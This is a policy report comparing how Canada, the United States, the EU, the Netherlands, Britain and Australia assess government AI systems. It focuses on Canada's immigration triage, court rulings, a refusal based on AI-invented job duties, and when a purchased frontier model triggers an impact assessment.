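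The study describes three asymmetries between the official account and what applicants experience. The epistemic asymmetry is about who understands the decision. IRCC and its reviewers can read a decision tree, while applicants compare bank balances and guess how much would have been enough. One user wrote that Canada had refused a friend a transit visa on financial grounds, though the friend had declared C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours.

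The jurisdictional asymmetry concerns where people apply from. Users asked whether a US visa would speed things up and whether their passport or visa office mattered. The AIA covers bias testing mainly for gender, with little on nationality or wealth. Applicants have some reason to suspect that country matters, since IRCC runs separate models for China, India and everywhere else. IRCC states that all three work the same way, but because the rules are secret, nobody outside the department can check whether similar applicants get similar treatment.

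The temporal-relational asymmetry concerns waiting. One user reported that the posted processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Another, who was expecting a baby in November and needed her parents' help, was unsure whether to reapply after a refusal. IRCC described refusals as reversible in its AIA, and a new application can formally reverse one, but a visa is much less useful if it arrives after a birth or wedding. Automatic approval may also widen the gap between applicants, because it speeds up easy cases and does much less for people with complicated ones.

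Reddit users are not a representative sample of visa applicants, and people with a refusal or a long wait probably have more reason to post than those who got a visa quickly. Deleted posts are also missing. The researchers treat the posts as individual accounts and do not claim that they represent public opinion. The users rarely mentioned an algorithm. They wrote about refusals, which officers issue, and about delays, which may have come from staffing, the number of applications or security checks. The study shows that the AIA left these applicants' most practical questions unanswered, but it does not measure the triage system's errors or bias and cannot show that triage lengthened anyone's wait.

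The study also gives some reason to doubt that secrecy protects against fraud. Applicants who do not know the criteria copy whatever seems to have worked for others, and some may distort their answers slightly to match. Officers then have more to verify, and later applicants wait longer. The researchers inferred these effects from the advice that users gave each other and did not measure them, but IRCC would need to weigh them against the benefit of keeping its rules secret.

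### Delay, nationality and missing results

IRCC could answer many of the questions about fairness from its own files. The sample it sends for full human review can show how often officers would reject applicants the software had marked for approval. This check guards against wrongful approvals, but it does not show how many routine applicants the software failed to recognise as routine. These applicants wait longer than they should. To find them, IRCC would have to compare waiting times and approval rates for similar applicants in different tiers and break down the results by nationality. The AIA did not require it to publish any such analysis.

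The visa models learn from officers' past decisions, so they can pick up any bias in those decisions. In 2022 a parliamentary committee examined study permits after the approval rate for French-speaking African applicants had fallen as low as 27%, and it concluded that racial bias was a factor. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that the rate had risen to 34% by 2023, against 38% for English-speaking African applicants. Those figures do not measure the visa models, because IRCC sorts study permits with a separate tool that uses only rules written by officers. But if past visa decisions contained a similar bias, a rule that favours people with an earlier approval would pass it on, because a person whom Canada had wrongly refused once would keep missing the fast route.

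New Canadian Media found no independent review of whether visa triage produces uneven results. IRCC told the outlet that officers treat applicants fairly regardless of their country, that its tools are mainly rules-based, and that refused applicants get written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. The Canadian Bar Association, however, worries that AI could hide exclusion and bias in immigration, and cites an Auditor General's report on permanent residence that found problems with automated tools.

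Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge a triage classification, and that the records they can request contain no simple note of whether triage played a part. The notice required at level II covers IRCC's general use of automation, but not what the software did with an applicant's own file.

### Chinook and the Federal Court

Much of the public argument about IRCC's software concerns Chinook, a different tool based on Microsoft Excel. It collects information from the department's case system into a spreadsheet so that officers can work through applications faster. IRCC states that Chinook uses no AI and does not sort files or recommend decisions. Even specialists confuse the two systems. *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026) calls Chinook a tool for triaging applications, which is the job of the advanced analytics models.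 IRCC lists an AIA for Chinook as in progress, although its own rule does not require one for tools that neither make nor recommend decisions.

*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews five Federal Court rulings about Chinook, none of which deals with the triage models. The court has applied its usual test from the Supreme Court's 2019 *Vavilov* decision, which requires officials to give reasons that are justified, transparent and intelligible.

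Objections to the software itself have failed. In *Haghshenas* (2023), IRCC had refused a man a work permit, and he argued that AI had helped make the decision through Chinook. The evidence showed that an officer had made the decision, and Justice Brown held that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant argued that Chinook had made the assessment unfair, but he had no evidence that it had caused the officer to overlook anything.

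Applicants have done better by challenging the officer's reasons. In *Safarian* (2023), a study permit case, the officer's notes were mostly stock phrases that appeared to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond accepted that officers may use stock phrases but found the reasoning illogical and set the refusal aside. In *Khosravi* (2023), the same judge found that the officer had not properly considered the applicant's study plan. He did not blame Chinook, but the ruling leaves room for applicants to challenge a decision when a tool shows the officer only part of an application.

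*Mehrara* (2024) comes closest to addressing record-keeping. Justice Battista set aside a study permit refusal because the officer had not dealt with detailed evidence about the applicant's career plans. He did not find that Chinook had caused the error or made the process unfair, but he warned that routinely deleting the material Chinook generates may not be best practice, especially where it includes risk indicators.

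This approach protects applicants against bad reasons, whatever software the officer used. In November 2026, *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reported a similar ruling. The judge found that the false citation undermined the decision, and that kind of finding applies whether AI or a person invented the citation. Triage is harder to challenge in court because it can delay a file or send it for closer examination without leaving any trace in the officer's reasons, and applicants must prove that a tool affected the outcome without knowing what it did. The court asks more of lawyers. In *Hussein* (2025), after a lawyer had submitted cases that did not exist, it held that lawyers must disclose their use of generative AI and verify the output.

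### Generative AI and the invented job duties

IRCC's newer tools do more than sort applications. Since 2020 the department has used AI to sort clients' emails, now about 4 million a year. GeoMatch, a two-year pilot that began in late 2025, suggests places where applicants might settle and has no effect on decisions. In early 2026 the department launched IRCC Assistant (Beta), an internal chatbot similar to ChatGPT, which staff can use for writing, summarising and analysis. Staff have also experimented with publicly available generative tools.

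IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* sorts uses of AI into three tiers. The low-risk tier covers administrative tasks outside the decision process, such as writing summaries. It also includes triaging applications, which is an odd fit. The medium-risk tier covers tools that inform decision-makers, such as those that flag simple files for a quick decision. The high-risk tier is for experimental uses that IRCC has no plans to adopt. The visa system both triages applications and flags simple files, and it has a moderate rating under the AIA.

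The department's rule on generative AI is hard to reconcile with its practice. In the February 2026 briefing note, IRCC stated that it does not allow generative tools to support decisions on client applications, but the same note lists generative AI for creating summaries among the technologies the department uses. An officer who relies on an AI-generated summary of an applicant's file is using it to support a decision, whatever the tool's tier.

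That month IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a researcher at McMaster University with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), the refusal letter stated that her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming. The *Toronto Star* broke the story in March. *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a post by haroldbasset on the technology forum Slashdot, quotes the newspaper's report. The letter said that Adé, a health scientist, wired control circuits and built robot panels, which were not her duties. It also carried a disclaimer that an officer had verified all generated content and that generative AI had not made or recommended the decision. The *Star* believed this was the first time IRCC had explicitly mentioned generative AI in a refusal.

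In April, Tusikov and Haggart wrote in Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, that IRCC had acknowledged using generative AI to reject the application. That goes further than the *Star*'s account, in which the department insisted that an officer had made the decision. That defence is weak, because the officer refused the application over duties that did not match, and those duties were invented. A tool can supply the whole factual basis for a refusal without recommending one. Tusikov and Haggart are right that the line between low and medium risk means little if a summary from a low-risk tool can decide a case this way.

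One refusal is not enough to estimate how often such errors happen, and it is unclear which tool produced the false duties. The visa triage models did not produce them, since they handle a different kind of application and do not write text. IRCC's public list of its tools, which has a column for each tool's AIA, includes no generative tool, though the department may not have updated the list since it launched the chatbot.

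## Assessment rules in the United States, Europe and Australia

Rules in the United States and the European Union set out which uses of AI need extra safeguards, rather than scoring systems as Canada's do, and most duties apply only to those uses. The Netherlands has a detailed human rights assessment, but the law does not generally require it. Britain makes departments publish a record of some tools but does not prescribe an assessment. Australia made assessment compulsory across its federal government only at the end of 2025.

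### The American "high-impact" test

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the AI rules for US federal agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from OMB's director known as M-25-21, replaced the Biden administration's policy. The memo applies to nearly all executive agencies, including independent regulators, but not to AI in national security systems. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow its risk rules.

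Under the memo, AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect may be on a person's civil rights or privacy, on access to jobs, housing, credit or government services, on health and safety, or on critical infrastructure and sensitive government assets. The classification does not depend on the contract's price or the model's capabilities.

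The memo lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including benefit decisions, fraud detection, hiring, medical diagnosis and risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking to enter the country. An official who thinks a listed use falls outside the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices: test the AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the AI in use, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, offer affected people a human review or appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. The impact assessment covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the model's capability, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule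 for reassessment. A colleague who did not help develop the AI reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

Canada's peer reviewers can come from outside government, but the American reviewer works for the agency. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk. The memo requires agencies to document their impact assessments but not to publish them. The Department of Labor keeps its assessment form in a "secure repository", according to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology.

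The memo covers software that a vendor runs. An agency without access to the source code, the model or the data must test the software another way, such as by querying it and studying the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. An agency can use the first method with any chat product. The second relies on the vendor to run the test honestly.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put the minimum practices in place. After that they had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply. The memo sets no other penalty and gives the public no rights enforceable in court.

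An American agency can avoid the deadline in two ways and, unlike a Canadian department, can approve its own exemption. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt out where possible, and the agency follows the minimum practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a minimum practice for a particular application, after finding in writing that the practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

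### How agencies read "principal basis"

The Biden administration's rules covered AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome. The "principal basis" test is narrower. In their 2025 inventories, the annual lists of AI uses they must publish, agencies placed 110 uses in a new category for those they had presumed high-impact and then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many agencies said this was because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden-era policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether a system meets that test, because AI usually informs a person who then decides. Friedler thought it much easier to tell whether AI was involved at all.

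Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Under the new wording, most of the uses in the old risk categories (175) kept a high-impact label. Agencies downgraded 32 uses and upgraded eight. They cited the principal-basis test for more than half of the downgrades, nine of which were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Some of the downgraded uses were serious, including a group of tools that helps FBI field offices triage threats.

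The memo lists hiring among the uses presumed to be high-impact. In August 2026, however, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI which helps to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact, as Alder (2026) reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*. The office reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work has supplied a separate justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a tool can summarise candidates and recommend some of them, which clearly affects who gets the job, and still avoid every safeguard.

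The office's argument is sound if the review happens. It may not have happened in the case of Kémy Adé, where Canada's immigration department stated that an officer had verified job duties that were invented. Under the American reading, a similar statement by an agency could remove the tool from the high-impact category and exempt it from the testing and monitoring that might show how often officers miss such errors.

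In a plainer case, the Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms, signed a $300,000 deal with the software company Palantir in January 2026 for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Its inspector general considered this a high-impact use, and fraud detection is on the memo's list. Managers disagreed, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reported that the agency had left the pilot out of its inventory and had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The agency had published its first inventory only that March, and GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that officials could not explain why there had been none before. The agency accepted the inspector general's recommendations.

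### What the American inventories show

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 of them, or 12.3%, as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The figures exclude the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

GovExec put the growth at 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings put it at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Part of the increase came from better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects. This also lowered the share of high-impact uses, which fell from 16.5% under the Biden categories. Without NASA, which now has only one high-impact use, the 2025 share would be about 14%, so the narrower definition is not the only reason for the fall.

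An agency must answer nine questions about risk management for every deployed high-impact use, including whether it has completed an impact assessment and whether someone independent has reviewed the use. Brookings found that more than 85% of these uses lacked some of the required information, but that figure probably reflects the entries before agencies' spring updates. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. Those 90 would be at least a fifth of all such uses in the government, which alone would put the share of complete entries above 15%. A blank field does not prove that the agency skipped the work, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

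FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. The answers varied widely:

- Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses out of deployment, either retiring them or returning them to an earlier stage.
- Labor reported that it had paused or ended every use that fell short. Its new inventory contained one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records.
- NASA stated that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed no completed independent review.
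- The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.
- The Environmental Protection Agency downgraded a records system, and its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.
- Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither replied nor posted an updated inventory.

The deadline had some effect, since a few agencies withdrew uses, but agencies could easily miss it without visible consequences. Homeland Security, whose tools are among the most contentious, posted its update in July, FedScoop reported. Its immigration officers use Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people by matching their photographs against a database. In January, FedScoop found from the department's inventory that officers were using the app before the department had finished the impact assessment or identified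 the potential impacts. The memo allowed this until April, but an assessment done after deployment can have little influence on the decision to deploy.

Agencies have issued few waivers. The Department of Energy waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it classed the tool as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver. An agency that can reclassify a use as not high-impact has little need for a waiver, and reclassification attracts less attention.

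Homeland Security's revised AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, creates a broader waiver power. The department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including the ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance. Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, quotes Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology: "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Bowman pointed out that the directive doesn't require independent review of waivers, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date. Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's reporting rules should still apply to the seven minimum practices, but they may not apply to a prohibition that exists only in the department's own directive.

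### General-purpose tools in the American rules

Under Vought's memo, each agency is to write a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 common office uses that an agency may report collectively, including first drafts, summaries of long reports, computer code and meeting transcripts. OMB considered it impractical to report every instance of AI in commercial software, but an agency must still report any high-impact use separately.

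Collective entries are a sensible way to avoid thousands of trivial ones, but they hide the scale of the largest deployments. An OMB official said in April 2026 that more than three quarters of large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. If one office begins using AI to summarise asylum files, that use stays hidden within a collective entry for summarising reports unless somebody in the office recognises it as high-impact and reports it.

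The Department of Energy tried classifying such a tool as a whole. Its Oak Ridge National Laboratory had listed Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio, a product for building custom assistants, as high-impact. In its April 2026 inventory, the department reclassified both as not high-impact, so the minimum practices no longer applied. It is hard to defend either label for every task laboratory staff might give Copilot.

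### The European Union's postponed assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. The rule applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

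High-risk systems include those for specified uses in education, employment, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. The Act also treats certain systems in critical infrastructure as high-risk, but Article 27 exempts them from its assessment requirement. A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a later human assessment. This exception resembles the American principal-basis test, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

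The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected, and the specific risks to them. It must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It can draw on the vendor's instructions, and in similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment or on one the vendor has done. This would save a small municipality a good deal of work, but it could also lead a buyer to adopt the vendor's view of the risks.

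The deployer notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results, using a template from the EU's AI Office. The authority does not have to approve the results before launch. Public bodies must also register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment. Entries for policing and migration go into a section that the public cannot see.

The penalty for failing to carry out the assessment required by Article 27 of the EU AI Act is unclear. The Act's provision for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover lists the general duties of deployers in Article 26, but not the assessment. National governments must set the penalties for other infringements, and they also decide how far they can fine their own public bodies.

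There is no record of compliance with Article 27 because the duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reported that month that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which Article 27 concerns, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A department that buys a frontier model in 2026 can therefore use it until December 2027 without an assessment under this article, though data protection law may still require an assessment of the privacy risks.

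The AI Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose models. It also treats a buyer as a system's provider if the buyer puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use that the vendor did not intend. The buyer then takes on the provider's duties, which include technical documentation and a conformity assessment. A benefits office that started to decide claims with a general chat product could therefore have to document a system that it did not build and cannot inspect. The rule gives public bodies a strong reason to keep such tools out of decisions, but its effect depends on managers knowing how their staff use them.

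### The Netherlands: a thorough method and a partial register

Dutch interest in these assessments owes much to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. In 2021 the interior ministry published a human rights assessment for algorithms, written by researchers at Utrecht University and known by its Dutch initials, IAMA.

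IAMA is a discussion guide and doesn't produce a score. A team that includes managers, lawyers and data specialists discusses why it would use an algorithm, the data and method, and how staff will act on the output. The team then identifies which fundamental rights the algorithm affects and how seriously, and judges whether the aim justifies the effect. This last step is more demanding for a department than Canada's four-grade ratings, because the team has to set out an argument that others can dispute. In 2022 the lower house of parliament called for the assessment to be compulsory before government bodies use algorithms to evaluate or make decisions about people, but the vote did not create a general legal duty.

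The government opened a public algorithm register in December 2022. It includes ministries, municipalities and other bodies, and an entry can state which assessments the organisation has carried out. Organisations face no general penalty for leaving a system out.

The best figures come from the Netherlands Court of Audit, which surveyed 70 central government organisations and reported in October 2024 that they had 433 AI systems, including experiments. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5% were in the register. The auditors warned that organisations had an incentive to classify systems as lower risk because the AI Act then imposes fewer duties. The count is two years old and the register has grown since, so the 5% figure is not a current estimate.

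An earlier audit suggests that paperwork is only part of the problem. In 2022 the Court examined nine government algorithms in detail, and six failed its basic requirements. A survey only of whether assessments had been completed would not have uncovered those faults.

The Dutch government has dealt with general-purpose tools separately. In December 2023 it told central government organisations not to use generative AI without a contract, which in principle excluded the public versions of products such as ChatGPT. They also had to assess privacy and algorithmic risks before using a contracted product. A government-wide position in 2025 relaxed these rules but kept conditions on use. The 2023 rule required an assessment because of the type of product, regardless of the effect it would have on a decision.

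### Britain's transparency records

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form for describing a tool to the public. The government introduced it in 2021, made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024, and later extended the requirement to some of the public bodies those departments oversee. A department must complete a record if a tool significantly influences a decision that affects the public or interacts directly with the public.

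The department that uses the tool writes the record. It describes what the tool does, who supplied it, what data it uses and how staff take part in the decision. It also lists the risks and any impact assessments already carried out. The standard does not require an algorithmic impact assessment, so a record can be complete without one. Data protection and equality law impose separate duties.

Departments had published only 33 records by January 2025, nearly a year after the standard became mandatory. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, criticised the lack of progress and warned that it put public trust at risk. The requirement is government policy, not statute, and there is no fine for a missing record.

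The number of records does not show Britain's compliance rate, because the country had no complete public list of the tools that needed a record. The American inventories have gaps, but they let outsiders compare high-impact uses with the safeguards agencies report for them.

The British test is the same for general-purpose and specialised tools. A department needs a record for a chatbot that answers questions from the public, but usually not for an assistant that civil servants use for drafting, unless the assistant comes to have a significant influence on decisions. The department has to notice when that happens.

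### Australia and New South Wales

Australia's first federal policy on responsible AI use took effect in September 2024. It required agencies to name accountable officials and publish a statement on how they use AI, but it did not make them assess each use. The Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees federal technology policy, issued a revised version that took effect on 15 December 2025. Agencies must now keep an internal register of the uses that fall within the policy, name an owner for each, and carry out an impact assessment. The policy does not cover Defence or the intelligence agencies.

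The impact assessment tool starts with a short risk screening. If the team rates every risk as low, it can stop there with a senior official's approval. Otherwise it completes a fuller assessment of fairness, reliability, privacy, transparency and human oversight. High-risk uses also need closer supervision within the agency. The agency's own staff carry out the assessments. The agency publishes the general transparency statement but does not have to publish individual assessments, so outsiders will find it harder to check a doubtful answer than they would in Canada.

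The policy phases in its new duties, and it is too early for a meaningful count of completed assessments. Experience at the Australian Taxation Office is not encouraging. The national audit office reported in early 2025 that about three quarters of the AI models the tax office was using lacked a completed data ethics assessment, a check the tax office had set for itself.

New South Wales, the most populous state, acted earlier. Its AI Assurance Framework became mandatory for state agencies in March 2022. Project teams assessed their own systems, and a state review body examined large or risky projects. The 2022 framework expressly exempted widely available commercial applications that an agency neither customised nor used in unintended ways. This exemption was reasonable for the software of early 2022. After ChatGPT appeared that November, an agency could argue that an uncustomised chatbot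 was exempt because it has very few unintended uses. The state has since revised the framework.

Australian federal guidance covers what public servants may enter into public generative AI tools and includes a reminder to check the output. The guidance governs the conduct of individual staff and the impact assessment covers particular uses, but neither assesses a model itself.

### The regimes compared

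| Regime | Trigger | Who assesses | What the public sees | If officials do not comply | Record | General-purpose tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | System helps to make an administrative decision | Department; peer review from level II | AIA and peer review, in full or summary | Treasury Board may act; no fixed penalty | 22 AIAs in the first five years | AIA asks whether a model is generative |
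| United States | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Agency; internal reviewer | Inventory and summaries of waivers, but not the assessment | Agency must stop the use | 445 high-impact uses in 2025; over 85% of deployed ones lacked some risk information, probably before spring updates | Express: agencies may report common office uses collectively |
| European Union | Public body or other covered deployer first uses a listed high-risk system | Deployer | For public bodies, a summary in a database, with policing and migration hidden | National penalties | None; duty starts in December 2027 | Express: a buyer who creates a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties |
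| Netherlands | No general legal trigger for IAMA | Organisation's own mixed team | Register entry | No general penalty | 433 AI systems in 2024; over half without a risk assessment, about 5% in the register | Express: separate government position on generative AI |
| United Kingdom | Tool significantly influences a decision with public effect, or deals directly with the public | No algorithmic assessment required; department writes the record | Transparency record | No fine | 33 records by January 2025 | No separate test |
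| Australia (federal) | Use meets the policy's risk criteria | Agency | General statement, but not the assessment | No fine | Too early to count | Express: staff guidance on public generative AI tools |
| New South Wales (2022 framework) | State project uses AI | Project team; state body for large or risky projects | No general duty to publish the assessment | No fine | No comparable count | Express: exempted uncustomised commercial products used as intended |

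## Which AI purchases have to be assessed

Canada's criteria for requiring an assessment are broader than the American ones. Software can meet them by giving an official information about a client, even if the official's decision rests mainly on something else. But the requirement depends on how a department's staff use a system, and signing a contract for the system does not by itself require an AIA. With a frontier model, the requirement may therefore arise long after the purchase, if it arises at all.

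### The five elements of scope

The 2023 text of the Directive covers any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision "or a related assessment about a client". The system must be in production, not in a test environment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's June 2025 scope guide breaks the rule into five elements, and a system must meet all of them to fall under the Directive.

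An AIA is required only if the user is a department under the Financial Administration Act. The Canada Revenue Agency is not covered, so it could use a frontier model to pick taxpayers for audit without completing an AIA. The Department of National Defence is covered, but the Canadian Armed Forces are not, because the Act does not count them as a department. If both used the same product to screen job applicants, only the department would have to complete an AIA. Under the 2023 text, agencies and Crown corporations can adopt the rules through an agreement with the Secretariat.

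National security systems are exempt under the broader Policy on Service and Digital. The Secretariat says its direction on them is still evolving. Its current advice, which is not binding, is that departments using such systems in administrative decisions should meet every requirement they can without harming national security. It notes that they can sometimes publish an AIA, since the questionnaire avoids sensitive information.

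Frontier models easily meet the date test. The Directive applies to systems that a department developed or procured after 1 April 2020, and to older ones that it has significantly modified since. A significant modification could be an upgrade to the system's analytical capabilities, a change in the clients it affects, or a move to a different service. Adding an AI summariser to a case management system from 2015 would probably count. Security patches, maintenance and a change of hosting do not.

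The system must also play a part in an administrative decision. Under the Directive, this is a decision that an authorised official makes with powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative, and that affects legal rights, privileges or interests. The scope guide also includes decisions that could affect them. Its examples are benefits and permits, entry to Canada, public service appointments, the approval of a medicine, and the launch of an investigation into someone's conduct. The client can be a business, a foreigner abroad or a federal employee. In doubtful cases, the department should ask its lawyers.

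Software needs an assessment only if it replaces or assists human judgement, whether or not it uses AI. A program that calculates a fee from a published formula doesn't meet this condition, nor does one that turns away applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age. Staff generally use frontier models to read, weigh or write something, so these models will nearly always meet it.

Last, the system must be in production. Calling a project a pilot does not exempt it if its output contributes to decisions about real clients. Tests on sample data or in a closed environment are exempt. Pure research is also exempt, because the Secretariat did not want to burden researchers or discourage them from exploring the technology.

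For most departments that buy a frontier model, then, the only element in real doubt is whether anyone will use the model in an administrative decision.

### How much help is enough

Before 2023, the Directive covered systems that a department used to "recommend or make" a decision. Some departments took this to exclude systems that gave lesser kinds of help. The Secretariat's policy team thought this was a misreading. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies explained that the Directive was meant to cover any system that could influence the process, including one that only recognised text in a client's documents. They proposed replacing "recommend" with "support", but the final text used neither word and referred instead to a "related assessment".

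According to the Secretariat's scope guide, a system partly automates a decision if it gives an officer information, makes an assessment that influences the officer, or takes one step in a series that leads to the result. The Directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision. A Canadian department therefore can't exempt a tool by arguing that a person reviewed its output before deciding, as American agencies have done to remove tools from their high-impact lists.

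### One licence, many answers

The Secretariat also lists examples of activities inside and outside the Directive's scope. The table applies the Secretariat's rules to a chat product that a department has given to all its staff. The fifth and sixth rows are interpretations of those general rules, not examples from the lists.

| What a member of staff does with the product | Does the Directive apply? | Reason |
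|---|---|---|
| Summarises an unclassified news article for colleagues | No | Listed as out of scope |
| Brainstorms, or drafts a document that affects nobody's rights | No | Listed as out of scope |
| Summarises a client's information for an officer deciding eligibility | Yes | Listed as in scope |
| Asks for a recommended course of action on a client's case | Yes | Listed as in scope |
| Translates a client's letter that an officer will rely on | Probably | The system gives the officer information for the decision |
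| Words a refusal letter after an officer has decided | Unclear | Drafting is usually out, but the text could supply reasons the officer never gave |
| Filters résumés to choose candidates for interview | Yes | Listed as in scope |

The official lists place a chatbot that directs clients to government websites out of scope and one that officers consult for a recommendation in scope. Because the same software can do both jobs, a label attached to the product at the time of purchase could not determine whether it has to be assessed.

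The guide also conflicts with the immigration department's strategy, which places AI-written summaries in a low-risk tier outside the decision process. The Secretariat's rules cover summaries of an applicant's file written for the officer who will decide. If a generative tool invented the job duties in Kémy Adé's refusal while producing such a summary, the department should have published an AIA for that use first.

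The first premise, that the purchase triggers an assessment, is therefore not generally true. It is nearly true when a department buys a model for one step of one programme, because the department knows when it buys the model that it will need an AIA before launch. Buying a general staff licence does not trigger an AIA, and although some of the later uses will require one, someone has to notice them.

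Shared products make this harder, because the assistant deputy minister responsible for the AIA may not have been involved in the purchase and may not know that officers have started pasting clients' files into a chat window.

Bitar and colleagues expected products of this kind to stay outside the Directive even after their proposed reform. They wanted the Directive to cover internal services, but noted that services one department provides to others, such as email and data centres, would seldom involve administrative decisions. The exception was a service that affected an individual employee's rights or interests.

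That exception has had some effect. According to the Government of Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat released an AIA in February 2024 for a pilot of Knockri, a staffing tool. In April 2024, Public Services and Procurement Canada, which administers federal pay, released one for an AI assistant meant to clear a backlog of pay cases. Both tools are internal, but an employee can lose pay or a job because of them.

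The one check on vendors before a purchase is the government's list of prequalified AI suppliers. Bitar and colleagues described the more than 100 companies on it as capable of meeting the Directive's requirements if a department hired them. Prequalification vets a company in general terms but does not show whether a particular product will meet the requirements in a particular programme. A department that gets its AI as part of an office software licence may also have no reason to consult the list.

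### What governs the office tools

Tools that don't trigger an assessment still have to follow the ordinary rules on security, privacy, information management and ethics. The Secretariat also suggests that departments comply with the Directive voluntarily when a system supports policy decisions. The other main documents are a guide for staff and a series of notices about particular products, and AI agents have separate guidance.

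The Government of Canada's *Policy on Service and Digital Announcements* dates the guide on generative AI to September 2023. The guide advises staff on how to use these tools responsibly, whichever product they have. The government's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* also lists a short version with dos and don'ts for daily work. Neither the guide nor the short version requires a department to publish anything about a tool before giving it to staff.

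The notices are more specific. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Microsoft Copilot for Work (Web Browser Chat Based Application) Policy Implementation Notice*, published on 13 January 2025, covers the chat version of Copilot, which came with the Microsoft licence Shared Services Canada had bought. Each institution decides whether to turn Copilot on. Those that do must first activate Microsoft's data protection setting, enable Copilot in the Edge sidebar and restrict sign-in to government accounts. Staff may enter only unclassified information, and institutions should encourage them to follow the generative AI guide.

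The notice does not mention an AIA. The Secretariat reserves the right to audit which institutions have enabled Copilot, but such an audit would not show what anyone used it for. The number of potential users also grew quickly. From April 2025, the Government of Canada's *Standardized Use of Microsoft Tools* aligned federal policy with the rollout of an enterprise Microsoft 365 licence, so that all employees would have the same basic tools.

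The limit on data probably does more than anything else in the notice to keep Copilot out of administrative decisions. A client's file normally contains personal information that departments must protect, so an officer who obeys the rule cannot paste it into Copilot. But this is a side effect of a security rule, and it disappears when a department gets a product cleared for more sensitive material. Many of the internal chatbots and generative tools in the federal AI register are already cleared for Protected B, the middle tier of protected information.

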